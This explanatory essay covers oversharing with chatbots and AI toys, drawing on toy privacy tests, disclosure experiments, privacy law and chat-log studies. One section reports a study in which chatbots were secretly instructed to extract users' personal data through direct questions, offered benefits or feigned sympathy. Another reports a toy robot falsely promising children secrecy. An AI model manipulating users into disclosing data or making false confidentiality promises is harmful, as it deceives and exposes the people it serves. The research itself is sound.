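# Oversharing with chatbots and talking toys, and what it does to privacy

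## What oversharing with a talking machine means, and where the words go

Conversational agents are programs that hold a conversation by text or speech. Some are standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT, and others are built into speakers, robots or toys. People tell them about illnesses, debts and quarrels, and these conversations are usually sent to a company's servers, where they may stay for months or years. Since at least the 1990s, psychologists and computer scientists have studied why people confide in machines. Regulators have focused especially on children, because a young child talking to a toy has little idea that a company receives what they say.

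The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes how the university's researchers filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, a soft toy from Curio Interactive that uses generative AI to converse. When a three-year-old told it, "I'm sad," the toy misheard and answered, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot." It then suggested continuing the fun and asked what to talk about next. The researchers worried that the reply may have signalled to the child that the sadness was unimportant, and the exchange also transferred data.

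### The path of one sentence

The sentence first reaches a microphone, and toys differ in when the microphone records. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, compared three AI toys for U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group. Kumma, a teddy bear from the company FoloToy, records only while somebody holds down a button in its paw. Miko 3, a small robot on wheels, starts recording after "Hey Miko" or "Hello Miko" and continues for ten seconds after the speaker stops. Grok, a stuffed rocket from the same maker as Gabbo (and unrelated to the AI model of the same name), records everything within range for as long as it is on. The testers noticed this when the toy joined a conversation they were having nearby and once commented on another toy. They did not test Gabbo, which may work differently.

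Software then has to turn the sound into text. Curio explains in *What Is COPPA and How Does It Protect Kids Using AI Toys* that it keeps no raw audio from a child and instead turns speech into a transcript, which an AI system processes to produce a reply. But Curio also states that it uses an outside speech-to-text service, so Murray and colleagues infer that the recording probably leaves the toy before anyone deletes it. Curio's promise not to keep audio does not rule out sending it. The error with "I'm sad" presumably also happened at this stage. If so, the misheard version went forward, and the transcript may contain a sentence the child never said.

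The text then goes to a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of writing how to continue a conversation. Most toymakers pay another company for access to one. Curio's privacy policy names Kids Web Services, Azure Cognitive Services, OpenAI and Perplexity AI as outside companies that may collect or keep children's personal information. Its competitors disclose less. Miko lists only categories, such as service providers and advertising partners, and Murray and colleagues could find no fine print on what FoloToy's toys collect. But a parent who had read Curio's whole policy would still not know whose model had processed the child's sentence. An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters for NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex* that Curio was not a customer, and Curio refused to tell them which model it uses.

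Curio stores the transcript for 90 days unless a parent deletes it sooner. Parents can read the full conversation in a phone app as it happens, and the PIRG testers found the text reasonably accurate. Miko's app gives parents only a summary of activity, with no transcript, and it showed 19 minutes of use in a week when the testers had run the robot for over an hour. Miko's policy allows the company to use transcripts to improve its voice recognition, so it can hold a much fuller record of a child's talk than the parent sees.

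Staff access to transcripts is the least documented part of the path. In its explanation for parents, Curio does not say which employees can open a transcript or why. The people who run a company's servers can usually access records that are stored there and open in a customer's app, but this is an inference from how such services generally work. The toy's replies can also end up on a server. Senate staff who captured the network traffic of a Miko 3 found what appeared to be all of its spoken replies, according to *Blumenthal and Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker*, from Senator Blumenthal's office. A reply often reveals what prompted it.

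### Self-disclosure, rapport and oversharing

The three-year-old's remark was self-disclosure, which means telling another party something personal about oneself. Researchers measure it by how much a person tells and how intimate it is. Some measure only willingness to disclose. Chen, Li and Ham (2024), in *Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues*, studied people's tendency to disclose in a hypothetical scenario. Such responses are weaker evidence than a record of what people did tell.

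Rapport is the sense of being liked, attended to and understood by a conversation partner. An anthropomorphic cue is a feature that makes a machine seem human, such as a name, a face, a voice, an expressed feeling or a memory of earlier talks. The toys PIRG tested have many such cues. Kumma introduces itself as "your best AI friend". Miko 3 comes with a card addressed to "Dear best buddy". When a tester asked Miko 3 how it would feel if the tester went away, it said it would be very sad.

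A manufacturer can build social cues into a machine, but rapport is something the person feels, and the cues don't always produce it. When a five-year-old told the talking toy Gabbo "I love you", it answered, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided."

Oversharing is self-disclosure that the speaker, or a child's parent, would not endorse if they knew who receives and keeps it. Intimacy alone does not determine whether a disclosure is oversharing. Few parents would mind a child saying "I'm sad" to a toy that worked out its reply internally and kept nothing, but some would mind if those words were kept in a transcript for 90 days. Parents in the Cambridge study were similarly divided. Many worried about what the toy might be recording and where the recordings went, while one told the researchers, "If it's sold, I want to buy it." An experiment that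 only counts disclosures therefore does not measure oversharing. The experimenters would also need to find out what people believed about the recipients, or how they felt once they knew who received and kept their words.

Disclosing things to a machine often helps the speaker. Someone describing symptoms to a health chatbot has good reason to be specific. Responsible adults should want an abused child to report it, whether to a person or a machine. An abusive parent would object to the report, so the definition of oversharing should give no weight to that objection. An app that shows a parent every word could endanger such a child.

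Whether a disclosure helps also depends on somebody acting on it. None of the toys that Murray and colleagues tested could automatically alert a parent when a sensitive subject came up. Emily Goodacre, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, warned that children may start telling a toy about their feelings instead of telling a grown-up. If they do, a company stores what the child said, but no adult responds to it.

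Companies collect some data without anybody telling the machine anything. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the toymaker Apitor of collecting the precise location of thousands of children without first getting their parents' verifiable consent. NBC News reported that Miko's policy allows the company to keep biometric data, including data on a user's face and "emotional states", for up to three years. A parent may object to silent collection as strongly as to oversharing, but the remedies differ, because making a toy less friendly does not stop location tracking.

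Voice recordings can capture both what people mean to disclose to a device and what they don't. A recording of a child saying "I'm sad" contains the words the child chose to say, but also the child's voice, which a scammer could copy from about three seconds of sound, according to one expert estimate that Murray and colleagues cite. An always-on toy can also pick up two parents across the room who think they are talking only to each other.

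### Computers as social actors

Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, communication researchers at Stanford University, argued in the 1990s that people apply social habits to machines they know to be machines, a thesis known as "computers are social actors". In one of the best-known experiments behind it, people completed a session with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave kinder ratings when they answered on that same computer than when they answered on a second computer or on paper, much as people soften their criticism to someone's face. The participants were experienced users who denied that they would ever be polite to a computer. On this account, words and turn-taking are enough to trigger the habit before people reflect on it, even if they don't believe the machine has feelings.

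Youngme Moon, who worked with Nass, later tested whether people's habit of answering one personal disclosure with another extends to computers. People gave a computer more intimate answers when it first displayed facts about itself, such as its processing speed, than when it displayed only the questions.

Chen and colleagues predict from this line of work that people disclose more when a computer follows the rules of human conversation. That does not necessarily follow, because embarrassment and fear of judgement are also social habits, and they make people say less. This may partly explain why experiments on human-like machines have found that disclosure rises in some cases and falls in others.

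The thesis fits young children awkwardly, because Nass and Reeves were explaining the behaviour of adults who knew they were dealing with machines. Fairplay, an American children's advocacy group, argues in its *AI Toys Advisory* (2025) that young children cannot yet tell the real from the manufactured, and may learn to trust an AI toy as they trust a caregiver. The children in London hugged and kissed Gabbo, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. Goodacre cautioned that this might be vivid imagination, and observations of 14 children cannot settle which explanation is right. The question may matter less for privacy than it seems to, because a child can know that Gabbo is a toy and still have no notion of a server, a transcript or a company that keeps one.

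### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher who works on information technology, set out a theory of privacy in 2004, called contextual integrity, that helps explain what is wrong in such a case. People tell each other things within settings, such as a clinic, a school or a family, and each setting has norms about who may pass on what to whom. Privacy is violated when information leaves the setting whose norms applied when it was shared. To check a flow of information, one specifies whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it passes, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. A doctor follows the clinic's norms by sending a patient's symptoms to a specialist, but breaks them by selling the same notes to the patient's employer.

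In the London exchange, the child is both the subject and the sender, and the information is a feeling. Small children ordinarily say "I'm sad" to a parent, a carer or a teddy bear. The adult listens in order to comfort them, perhaps tells the other parent, and soon forgets, while the teddy bear keeps no record. A Curio toy adds the company and its outside processors as recipients, and the terms become those of a privacy policy with a 90-day storage period. This breaches the norms under which small children usually share their feelings, even if nobody ever misuses the transcript.

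Curio states that it takes no child's data without a parent's express consent and does not train its AI on children's data, so it could argue that the parent has agreed to a new setting with its own norms. Nissenbaum's theory allows this if the new flow of information serves the setting's purposes at least as well as the old one did. Sending a child's words to a speech recogniser is fairly easy to justify, since the toy cannot answer without it. Storing them for three months is harder to justify, though the parent of a three-year-old may well want to check what the toy has been saying. But Curio markets Grok for ages 3 to 12, and a parent who follows a twelve-year-old's confidences in real time is doing something close to reading a diary.

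The case against Miko 3 is simpler because the robot made an explicit promise. NBC News reported that when PIRG's testers asked whether it would pass on what they told it, it replied, "I won't tell anyone else what you share with me." Miko's policy, however, allows the company to share children's data with other firms. Raicu compares the promise with the policy in *Bunnies that Switch Voices, Sunflowers that Claim to Be Cacti*. A child who believed the robot would be confiding in it with an expectation of secrecy that the company had never agreed to.

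### COPPA and the GDPR

Legislators have relied largely on age limits and consent. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), which the FTC enforces, covers personal data that companies collect online from children under 13, including through toys that send data to a company's servers directly or through a phone app. The company must first obtain verifiable parental consent, using a method reasonably likely to show that the person agreeing is the parent. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, protects people of every age, so it covers an adult who tells a chatbot "I'm sad", while COPPA does not. It requires a legal ground, such as consent, for any use of personal data. When an online service relies on consent, a parent must give or authorise it for a child under 16, though member states may lower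 that age to as little as 13. The GDPR's provisions on children are informally called GDPR-K.

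## The virtual interviewer experiment: do people confide more in a machine that seems human?

In 2014 Gale Lucas, a social psychologist at the University of Southern California, published an experiment with Jonathan Gratch, Aisha King and Louis-Philippe Morency. Researchers still cite it when they argue about why people confide in machines. The experiment used Ellie, an on-screen character that interviews people to screen them for psychological distress. Ellie speaks, nods, smiles and asks follow-up questions. It looked and sounded the same to everyone, but the team varied what they told people about who was running it.

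### One interviewer, two descriptions

*It's Only a Computer*, a conference paper by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, reports that the team recruited 239 adults through the classified ads website Craigslist. The team told some participants that Ellie used artificial intelligence. It told the others that Ellie was like a puppet, controlled by a colleague in another room who would watch, listen and choose from a set of recorded lines. The team told both groups that the system preserved their anonymity, and nobody else sat in the room with them. Regardless of what it had told participants, the team had a person operate Ellie in some sessions and a program in others, so some people who thought they were talking to software had a human listener.

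The interview opened with easy questions, such as where the person was from. It moved on to symptoms, such as trouble sleeping, and closed with cheerful topics, such as what the person was most proud of. Participants then filled in questionnaires, including one on how afraid they had been that the interviewer would think badly of them, which the researchers treated as fear of self-disclosure. Another measured impression management, the habit of presenting oneself as better than one is.

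People who believed a program was running Ellie averaged 16.54 on the fear scale, compared with 18.61 for people who believed a hidden operator was. The paper reports this gap as 0.75 standard deviations, but its own averages and test statistic imply a modest effect of about 0.39. At that size, a randomly chosen person who believed in the program would report less fear than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 61 times in 100. The gap in impression management was similar, at 0.37 standard deviations, and only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Whether a program or a person actually operated Ellie made no difference to either score.

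The researchers also discarded 21 sessions because the hidden operator had found out what the participant believed. They then dropped everyone who, when asked afterwards, named the wrong kind of controller. This left 154 people, and system failures removed another nine sessions. By subtraction, about 64 people failed the question about who was in control, more than a quarter of those recruited. Dropping them could bias the result, because it removed suspicious people who were told that Ellie was a program and didn't believe it, but kept equally suspicious people who were told about the operator. If suspicious people are also more afraid of being judged, the operator group would look more fearful for that reason alone.

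To explain the effect, Gratch and colleagues distinguish the physical presence of an interviewer from the belief that somebody is judging the answers as they are given. They held physical presence constant by leaving every participant alone, and they argue that removing the belief is enough to make people more open. One of Lucas's participants, who had heard about the operator, complained afterwards, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." Gratch and colleagues also draw on an earlier review by Suzanne Weisband and Sara Kiesler, which found that people disclose more on computer forms than by traditional methods, especially about things that are illegal or stigmatised. Weisband and Kiesler attributed this partly to "an illusion of privacy, the impression that responses 'disappear' into the computer".

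The explanation matters for privacy because people in the program group felt safe even though the experimenters had told them that the system took in sound and video. People seem to fear a listener forming an opinion of them right then, and they more easily forget that a stranger might read the transcript later.

### What people said to Ellie

The conference paper contains only self-reports, as its authors acknowledge. The journal version adds two measures: observers rated the program group as more willing to disclose, and people in that group showed more sadness in their faces. These are better evidence than a questionnaire, but a rating of willingness does not show what people disclosed. Journalists did not always make this distinction. Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* reported that people had disclosed more honestly and openly.

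Speech measurements from the same project were less encouraging. In *People hesitate more, talk less to virtual interviewers than to human interviewers*, Faust and Artstein analysed 183 interviews in which human operators controlled Ellie and 74 in which a human interviewer sat facing the participant. In the later rounds, the team had again told participants at random either that Ellie was autonomous or that a person controlled it. What they were told made no difference to how many words they spoke, how long they talked or how often they hesitated. Those told Ellie was autonomous may still have said more intimate things in the same number of words.

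Participants said a median of 4,432 words to the human interviewers and 1,297 to Ellie. This is weak evidence that they preferred confiding in a person, because how much people tell a machine depends partly on how much it asks. Ellie had a fixed stock of lines and eventually ran out, while the human interviewers could follow up on whatever they had just heard.

Lucas later tested the interviewer on a subject where honesty could have bad consequences. In 2013, 29 members of the Colorado National Guard had just returned from a year in Afghanistan. *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) compared how they answered three questions about post-traumatic stress on the official form that goes into a soldier's health record, on an anonymous version of that form, and in conversation with a virtual interviewer. The soldiers reported more symptoms to the interviewer than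 on either form. However, the analysis excluded five of the 29 because of technical failures, and in a second, larger sample the difference between the interviewer and the anonymous form only approached statistical significance.

This study measured disclosure itself. Because the anonymous form and the interviewer offered much the same protection from consequences, Lucas and colleagues credit the additional reports to rapport. But the design leaves other explanations open. Every soldier completed the anonymous form before meeting the interviewer, and the team had reworded the questions to fit a conversation. A second chance to think about a nightmare, or a gentler question about it, might have produced some of the difference.

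### Machines that behave like people

The rival account is that people open up because a machine treats them as a person would. Its classic support is Moon's experiment with the computer that disclosed first, published in 2000. Moon also found that people work up from trivial subjects to intimate ones with a computer, as they do with each other. She measured behaviour, using the answers people typed. But her computer had no face or voice. It followed a rule of human conversation without seeming human in any other way, so the experiment doesn't show that faces, names or claims of feeling make people confide more.

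Attentive listening may have a similar effect. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) summarises research showing that people disclose more to a robot they perceive as empathetic, and more to a language-model agent that responds with empathy than to one that sticks to facts. It also describes the human listeners who get people to open up as both warm and non-judgemental, so it is hard to tell from studying them which quality encourages disclosure.

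Virtual interviewers also built more rapport when they nodded or murmured at fitting moments rather than at random, according to earlier experiments that Lucas and colleagues review. Ellie's designers originally had the character murmur to show attention, but Faust and Artstein report that participants in early tests took the murmurs as attempts to interrupt and stopped talking, so the operators used nods instead.

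A human-like appearance alone has had little effect. In *Nudging online privacy behaviour with anthropomorphic cues*, Rodríguez-Priego, van Bavel and Monteleone (2021) tested whether a human-like figure would make people more careful with personal data. They asked 1,217 people in Germany, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom to try out a mock search engine. Some saw a plain page, some saw a picture of a woman who looked like a customer service agent, and some saw the same woman moving her head and following the cursor with her eyes. Participants then chose one question to look up from each of three sets. One question in each set revealed personal information, for example by asking when the participant's own bank was founded.

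The researchers expected the woman to make people feel watched and so disclose less. Instead, 59% of those who saw the still picture chose at least one revealing question, compared with 50% of those who saw the plain page. The share was 57% for the moving figure, which did not differ significantly from the plain page. Rodríguez-Priego and colleagues suggest that both versions of the woman raised trust, but that the moving figure's following eyes also made people feel watched, which cancelled out the effect. Participants did report feeling slightly more observed by the moving figure, but the difference between 57% and 59% was nowhere near significant. The effect of the still picture also disappeared when the researchers counted how many revealing questions each person chose.

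Participants in this experiment made real choices without noticing that they were revealing anything, so their choices are closer to oversharing than most laboratory measures are. They are weak evidence about confiding, though. Nobody held a conversation, and people may have picked a question because it looked easy. The pages with the woman also linked to the site's privacy policy, which might have reassured people by itself.

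*From robots to chatbots*, a review of research on human-AI interaction, describes another experiment in which a visual cue had the opposite effect. People disclosed less to a counselling chatbot when it had a visual cue, especially if its personality was introverted.

### Results that fit neither account

Guy Laban and colleagues at the University of Glasgow tested two predictions, and neither held. The first was that people would disclose more to a machine than to a person, as expected if believing they are talking to a program makes them more open. The second was that they would disclose more to a robot with a body than to a voice without one, as expected if human-like behaviour makes them more open. *Tell me more! Assessing interactions with social robots from speech* (Laban, George and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments with 26, 27 and 61 people. Every participant answered questions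 from a human, a small humanoid robot called NAO and a Google smart speaker. The experimenter played the human, and he also operated both machines from outside the room while participants believed the machines were autonomous.

In the largest experiment, people gave the human an average of 127 words per answer, the robot 86 and the speaker 85. The mid-sized experiment showed the same pattern, and the smallest found no significant difference. So the robot's body, gestures and nods did not lengthen answers on average. In the mid-sized experiment, people felt they had disclosed more to the robot than to the speaker, although they spoke 46 words to the robot and 47 to the speaker. Questionnaires alone would have suggested that the robot's body led people to disclose more.

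In a health interview study published in 2008, Kiesler and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared a humanoid robot with a similar-looking character on a screen. People treated the robot as more human and were more engaged by it, yet they admitted less to it about undesirable behaviour. This may be because people feel more judged by a machine with a more convincing social presence.

To study the effects of disclosure, Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner had 98 people talk online about either their feelings or plain facts with a partner described as a chatbot or a person. A human typed the replies in both cases. *Replika in the Metaverse* quotes their 2018 finding that people who disclosed to the supposed chatbot gained as much emotionally, relationally and psychologically as those who disclosed to a person. Talking about feelings helped more than talking about facts. Because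 the researchers assigned the kind of disclosure, the study does not show that either description makes people tell more. It does show that an explanation based only on whether people think they are talking to a machine misses much of what they get from confiding, and those benefits give them a good reason to come back.

More recent experiments have reversed Lucas's result. Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, introduced one chatbot as "Chatbot D12" and an identical one as a human research assistant called Sam. The 22 participants wrote longer answers to Sam and felt that they had disclosed more. According to Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, most of them suspected that Sam was a chatbot too. If so, the name and introduction changed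 their behaviour without changing their belief, much as Nass and Reeves would have predicted. The participants' answers to D12 were shorter but more emotional, so which chatbot drew more disclosure depends on the measure.

Twenty-two people is a very small sample, but a much larger experiment supports the same conclusion. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had 492 university students exchange answers to increasingly personal questions with an unseen partner. The partner's answers came either from real students or from a language model writing as invented ones. When participants saw the label "AI", they wrote shorter replies and felt less close to the partner. When the researchers labelled the model's answers as human, participants felt closer to it than to the real students during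 emotional exchanges. The researchers attribute this to the greater self-disclosure in the model's answers. Good listening cannot explain the result, because the researchers had prepared every answer in advance and the partner could not respond to anything a participant wrote.

### Understood and unjudged

These findings could be consistent if people confide when they feel both understood and unjudged. Ellie listened equally well to both of Lucas's groups, which differed only in their fear of judgement. The soldiers were anonymous both on the form and in the interview, but only the interviewer offered rapport. Kiesler's robot engaged people but may have made them feel judged.

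*Beyond Anthropomorphism* (Shibuya, 2026) comes closest to testing the two feelings together. It uses an online survey of 2,400 people in Japan who had answered questions about their use of generative AI. The survey asked whether they had consulted an AI about matters they could not tell others. Shibuya measured the sense of being unjudged by whether respondents selected a statement that they need not worry what the AI thinks because it is not human. He measured the sense of being understood by their agreement that the AI's logic or way of thinking resembled their own.

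| How respondents saw the AI | People | Had confided something they could not tell others |
|---|---|---|
| Neither unjudging nor similar in thinking | 1,986 | 8.9% |
| Similar in thinking only | 262 | 16.8% |
| Unjudging only | 91 | 40.7% |
| Both | 61 | 52.5% |

Feeling both unjudged and understood is not linked to any clear extra increase in confiding beyond the two separate increases. Adding those increases to the baseline predicts a rate of about 49% for people who reported both perceptions, and with only 61 people in that group, the actual 52.5% is well within the margin of error. Feeling unjudged goes with a much larger increase than feeling understood. Neither perception seems necessary, since 176 of the 289 people who had confided something reported neither.

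The survey also can't establish cause and effect. Its data were all self-reported at a single time, and someone who has already told an AI a secret may explain it afterwards by saying there was no need to worry about the AI's opinion. Shibuya calls the study exploratory and describes the results as associations.

Experiments that try to make people feel understood have given mixed results. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that asks what is worrying the user and then takes on an invented biography with the same worry. A student anxious about finding work might talk to a supposed graduate who once struggled to get into the field. Among the 170 people whose sessions the researchers analysed, this version earned higher ratings for rapport and personal relevance than a chatbot without a persona or one that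 offered stock remarks such as "I've felt that too". These ratings came from questionnaires and do not show that anyone confided more. The method also depends on disclosure, because the chatbot cannot invent a matching biography until the user has described the problem.

A machine's stories about itself can also lead people to disclose less. Pineda, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Small Talk to Rapport*, had 50 people sort pipe fittings beside an industrial robot arm that used a language model to make small talk. With half of them, the arm said little about itself. With the rest, it mentioned invented experiences, and 46% of its remarks contained some self-disclosure, against 17% for the reticent version. Participants disclosed more to the reticent arm, the opposite of what Moon's experiment would lead one to expect. On a seven-point questionnaire, those with average experience of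 working alongside robots rated their own disclosure almost a point higher with that version. The researchers also coded what people said, and found that the total number of words was about the same in both groups.

Perhaps people found an industrial arm with a personal history absurd or dishonest, whereas Moon's computer disclosed only plausible facts about computers. Pineda and colleagues did not compare true disclosures with invented ones, so this is a guess. Other findings are also mixed. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* cites one self-disclosing chatbot that encouraged users to share deeper thoughts over time, and another whose deep disclosures did not create intimacy.

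The studies in which people wrote or said more to a human are the hardest to fit into this reconciliation. Laban's participants believed that nobody was listening live when they talked to the machines, and they still said less. The subject may explain part of this. Laban and Warren-Smith mostly asked about work, hobbies, health and social life, where people have little to be ashamed of and may put more effort into talking to someone who can care about the answer. Lucas asked about psychological symptoms. If the subject matters in this way, people should disclose more about shameful subjects when the listener is called a program, and less about ordinary ones. Kleinert's emotional questions don't fit this explanation neatly, because they were personal and the AI label still shortened the replies, though personal questions aren't necessarily shameful.

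An experiment could settle much of this by varying the label, the quality of the listening and the shamefulness of the subject together, and having coders judge how intimate the answers are. None of the studies here did all of that. The evidence that people confide more when they feel unjudged seems stronger where they have something to hide. The evidence that listening and well-chosen reciprocity encourage people to confide seems stronger than the evidence that a face or a body does.

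The most troubling possibility for privacy is that telling people they are talking to a machine could make them less guarded. A notice that reads "you are talking to an AI" is accurate, but it resembles what Lucas's team told the group that reported less fear, and it gives no information about who will keep what people say. None of these experiments measured how people felt once they knew who would keep their words, so we don't know how much of the disclosure was oversharing.

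## Chatbots told to collect personal data, and what ordinary chat logs contain

The experiments with Ellie and later machines were meant to explain why people confide, but someone who runs a chatbot may care only about getting them to talk. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested how well chatbots could do this by randomly assigning 502 adults to talk to one of twelve chatbots, nine of which had hidden instructions to collect personal information.

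### Three ways of asking

The team recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Participants could talk about anything they liked and knew only that the study was about their experience of using a chatbot. The researchers built the twelve chatbots by combining three freely available language models with four sets of instructions. One set was the ordinary instruction to chat, and the other three told the model to collect personal details in different ways. The models normally refuse to press users for such details, but the written instructions got round this without retraining.

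Software then counted the pieces of personal information in each conversation, using 103 categories, and participants rated how risky and trustworthy the chatbot seemed. The researchers also checked some participants' answers against their Prolific records and confirmed that 40 people had given false details.

| Chatbot | What it did | Personal data collected | Perceived privacy risk | Confirmed cases of false details |
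|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Chatted, with no instruction to collect | Least, mostly close to zero | Low | 3 |
| Direct | Openly asked for personal details throughout | Most, level with benefit-first | High | 16 |
| Benefit-first | Answered the user's request, then asked | Most, level with direct | High | 17 |
| Social | Did the same, but also sympathised, told stories about other people and promised confidentiality | More than ordinary, less than the other two | Lowest of the three collecting versions | 4 |

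Zhan and colleagues plot the amounts in a chart without stating averages, so the gaps are hard to quantify. Participants most often gave their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health conditions and income.

The paper's abstract misleadingly calls the social strategies the most effective. The direct and benefit-first chatbots both collected significantly more than the social one. The social chatbot did better on trust. People trusted it about as much as the ordinary chatbot and were no more likely to report giving it false details. It may have collected the most true information, but this is unknown because the researchers did not subtract false details from the totals.

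Comparing the benefit-first and social chatbots is the most useful way to see the effect of rapport, because the social version had the same instructions plus the warmth. All three collecting versions asked for personal details about equally often, so adding warmth reduced how much people disclosed while making the questions seem more acceptable. People showed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the direct chatbot and 19% of those with the benefit-first one. One participant said of the direct version, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Nobody reported discomfort with the social version, although a few people found its stories inauthentic.

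People gave the ordinary chatbot fewer personal details than they gave the other three simply because it seldom asked for them and they mostly didn't volunteer them.

The researchers also tried a web form on 50 new people, who were told that giving personal details would get them a more personalised chatbot. Only 12 filled in anything, and four of those gave false information. When the benefit-first chatbot ran on the largest model, 39 of 40 people disclosed something to it, as did 40 of 43 with the social one. People also gave the chatbots more detail. One person wrote "I like country music" on the form, while another, who had asked the social chatbot for honeymoon advice, told it that they had met their partner at 16 and that their mother still opposed the match. The comparison somewhat favours the chatbots, because the form had a skip button and the researchers chose the two chatbots that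 had been most successful at collecting data, but I doubt that explains the whole gap.

 

At the end, the researchers told the participants the real purpose of the study and let them withdraw their data. The paper does not report how many did so, which would have been a rough measure of oversharing.

### From the trial to everyday chatbots

Everyday assistants are not normally told to gather personal details, so their closest match in the trial is the ordinary chatbot, which collected almost nothing. But outsiders can publish their own chatbots on popular services, and Zhan and colleagues count more than three million in OpenAI's store alone. When they gave their instructions to GPT-4, one of OpenAI's models, it responded to invented users much as the free models did. Participants also said they would be about as willing to tell ChatGPT the same things.

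A product can also ask many personal questions even when nobody intends to collect the answers. A companion chatbot that tries to keep a conversation going will ask about the user's day, family and feelings, and the company will still receive the replies. The trial suggests people answer most such questions, since the two chatbots in the form comparison got replies to 84% and 88% of their requests for personal information.

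The trial may also understate what people tell everyday chatbots, because its participants were paid to chat for one short session and many had no pressing problem. Someone with a worrying symptom has a reason to give details before the chatbot asks. But participants may have been more open because they trusted the university running the study. The largest of the three models drew out the most information, so today's much stronger models might draw out even more, though a comparison of three models is weak evidence for that.

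For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), Cao, Laabadli and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans in the summer of 2025 about the chatbots they already used. All of them had at some point felt that a chatbot showed empathy. Almost all said they told a chatbot more when it seemed empathic, and some had discussed grief or trauma. Most had done nothing to protect their privacy. A few avoided voice conversations because they found it too easy to get carried away when speaking.

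Almost all of them described the chatbot's empathy as a programmed imitation, and most did not think it could share their feelings or care about them. They opened up because it seemed to understand their situation, responded without judgement and gave useful advice. Some found confiding less embarrassing because they knew it was a program, while others lost interest if it seemed too robotic. Cao and colleagues conclude that reminding users they are talking to a machine is unlikely to remove the privacy risk.

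A few participants assumed that a chatbot built to be empathic would also protect their data better. A chatbot can sound warm and still keep data for a long time, so this belief could lead people to overshare. But when a chatbot failed at a task and then sympathised with the user's frustration, some participants felt manipulated, and one said this made them less open.

The interviews rely on people's own accounts of their behaviour, and the researchers excluded anyone who had never found a chatbot empathic, so the interviews cannot show that empathy caused the extra disclosure. Their findings on perceived risk fit the trial's reasonably well. But the trial's social chatbot collected less personal data than the blunter chatbots, which is a reason to be careful with people's impressions of how much they tell.

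### What people type

Chat logs don't rely on people's memories. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), an early study of such logs, examined 5,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million exchanges with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. WildChat's creators offered people free access to the models in return for permission to share their conversations.

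Software found names, addresses or other potentially identifying details in more than 70% of the sample. But that figure includes names of organisations and of characters in stories, and the software sometimes mistook computer code for personal data. Almost 15% of the sample touched on a sensitive subject that such software is not built to detect, such as drug use or sexual preferences. WildChat's users may also be unusual, since free access could attract people with requests they would rather not make from their own accounts.

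The study's software flagged identifying details in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. People pasted in work emails, a reference letter about a named student and, in one case, a real passport number. They shared these details, often somebody else's, because the documents they needed help with contained them, not because they were confiding in the chatbot.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examines chat logs that are closer to ordinary use. In February 2026, 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated their complete ChatGPT histories, a total of 179,057 conversations. Software removed names and locations, and a language model running on the researchers' own computers then searched the users' messages for personal health information. Two people checked 200 of the model's decisions and agreed with 94% of them.

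Zaman and Hoque report that 21.31% of the conversations contained personal health information. Their breakdowns by risk, sex and country each add up to 37,828 conversations, or 21.13%, so the first figure may be an error. Their definition of personal health information is broad. About two thirds of these conversations were rated only "low risk", a score that covers things like diet, exercise or the user's age. Roughly 7% of all conversations covered more serious matters, such as active symptoms, a named clinic or a stigmatised condition. The researchers classed about half of those, 3.6% of the total, as high or extreme risk.

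Some of the health information may not be about the user. The researchers told the model to assume that any symptom, drug or test result belonged to the user unless the user said otherwise, so a student's homework question could count as a disclosure. The risk scores reflect the type of information, and nobody tested whether a stranger could identify the users.

High-risk conversations were more common in Brazil (5.5%) than in the other three countries (3.2% to 3.4%). Zaman and Hoque suggest that long waits for public health care lead Brazilians to ask ChatGPT instead. They did not test this, but some people do disclose symptoms to a chatbot because they have no quick way to see a doctor, and they would lose that help if they followed advice to stop.

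### How memory carries a disclosure forward

A chatbot without memory starts each conversation with no information about the user. ChatGPT's original memory feature changed this. When a message contained something that seemed useful for later, the model saved a short note about it in a separate store and could use the note in future conversations. Users had to delete the notes themselves.

Users seldom asked for these notes. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 of them from ChatGPT users who had obtained their data under the GDPR and donated it. In 96% of cases, the message that prompted the note contained no request to remember anything. Zaman and Hoque found that 95% of the 7,051 entries in their larger sample were also unrequested. Both teams searched for phrases such as "remember this", so they could have missed requests worded differently,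 but probably too few to change the finding.

OpenAI told users in its help pages that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked. It also said it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user requested it. But Dash and colleagues found health information in the saved notes of 35% of participants, apparently counting only the 65 people who had any notes. The exact share is uncertain because they used a language model to label the notes, and it agreed with human labellers only 74% of the time.

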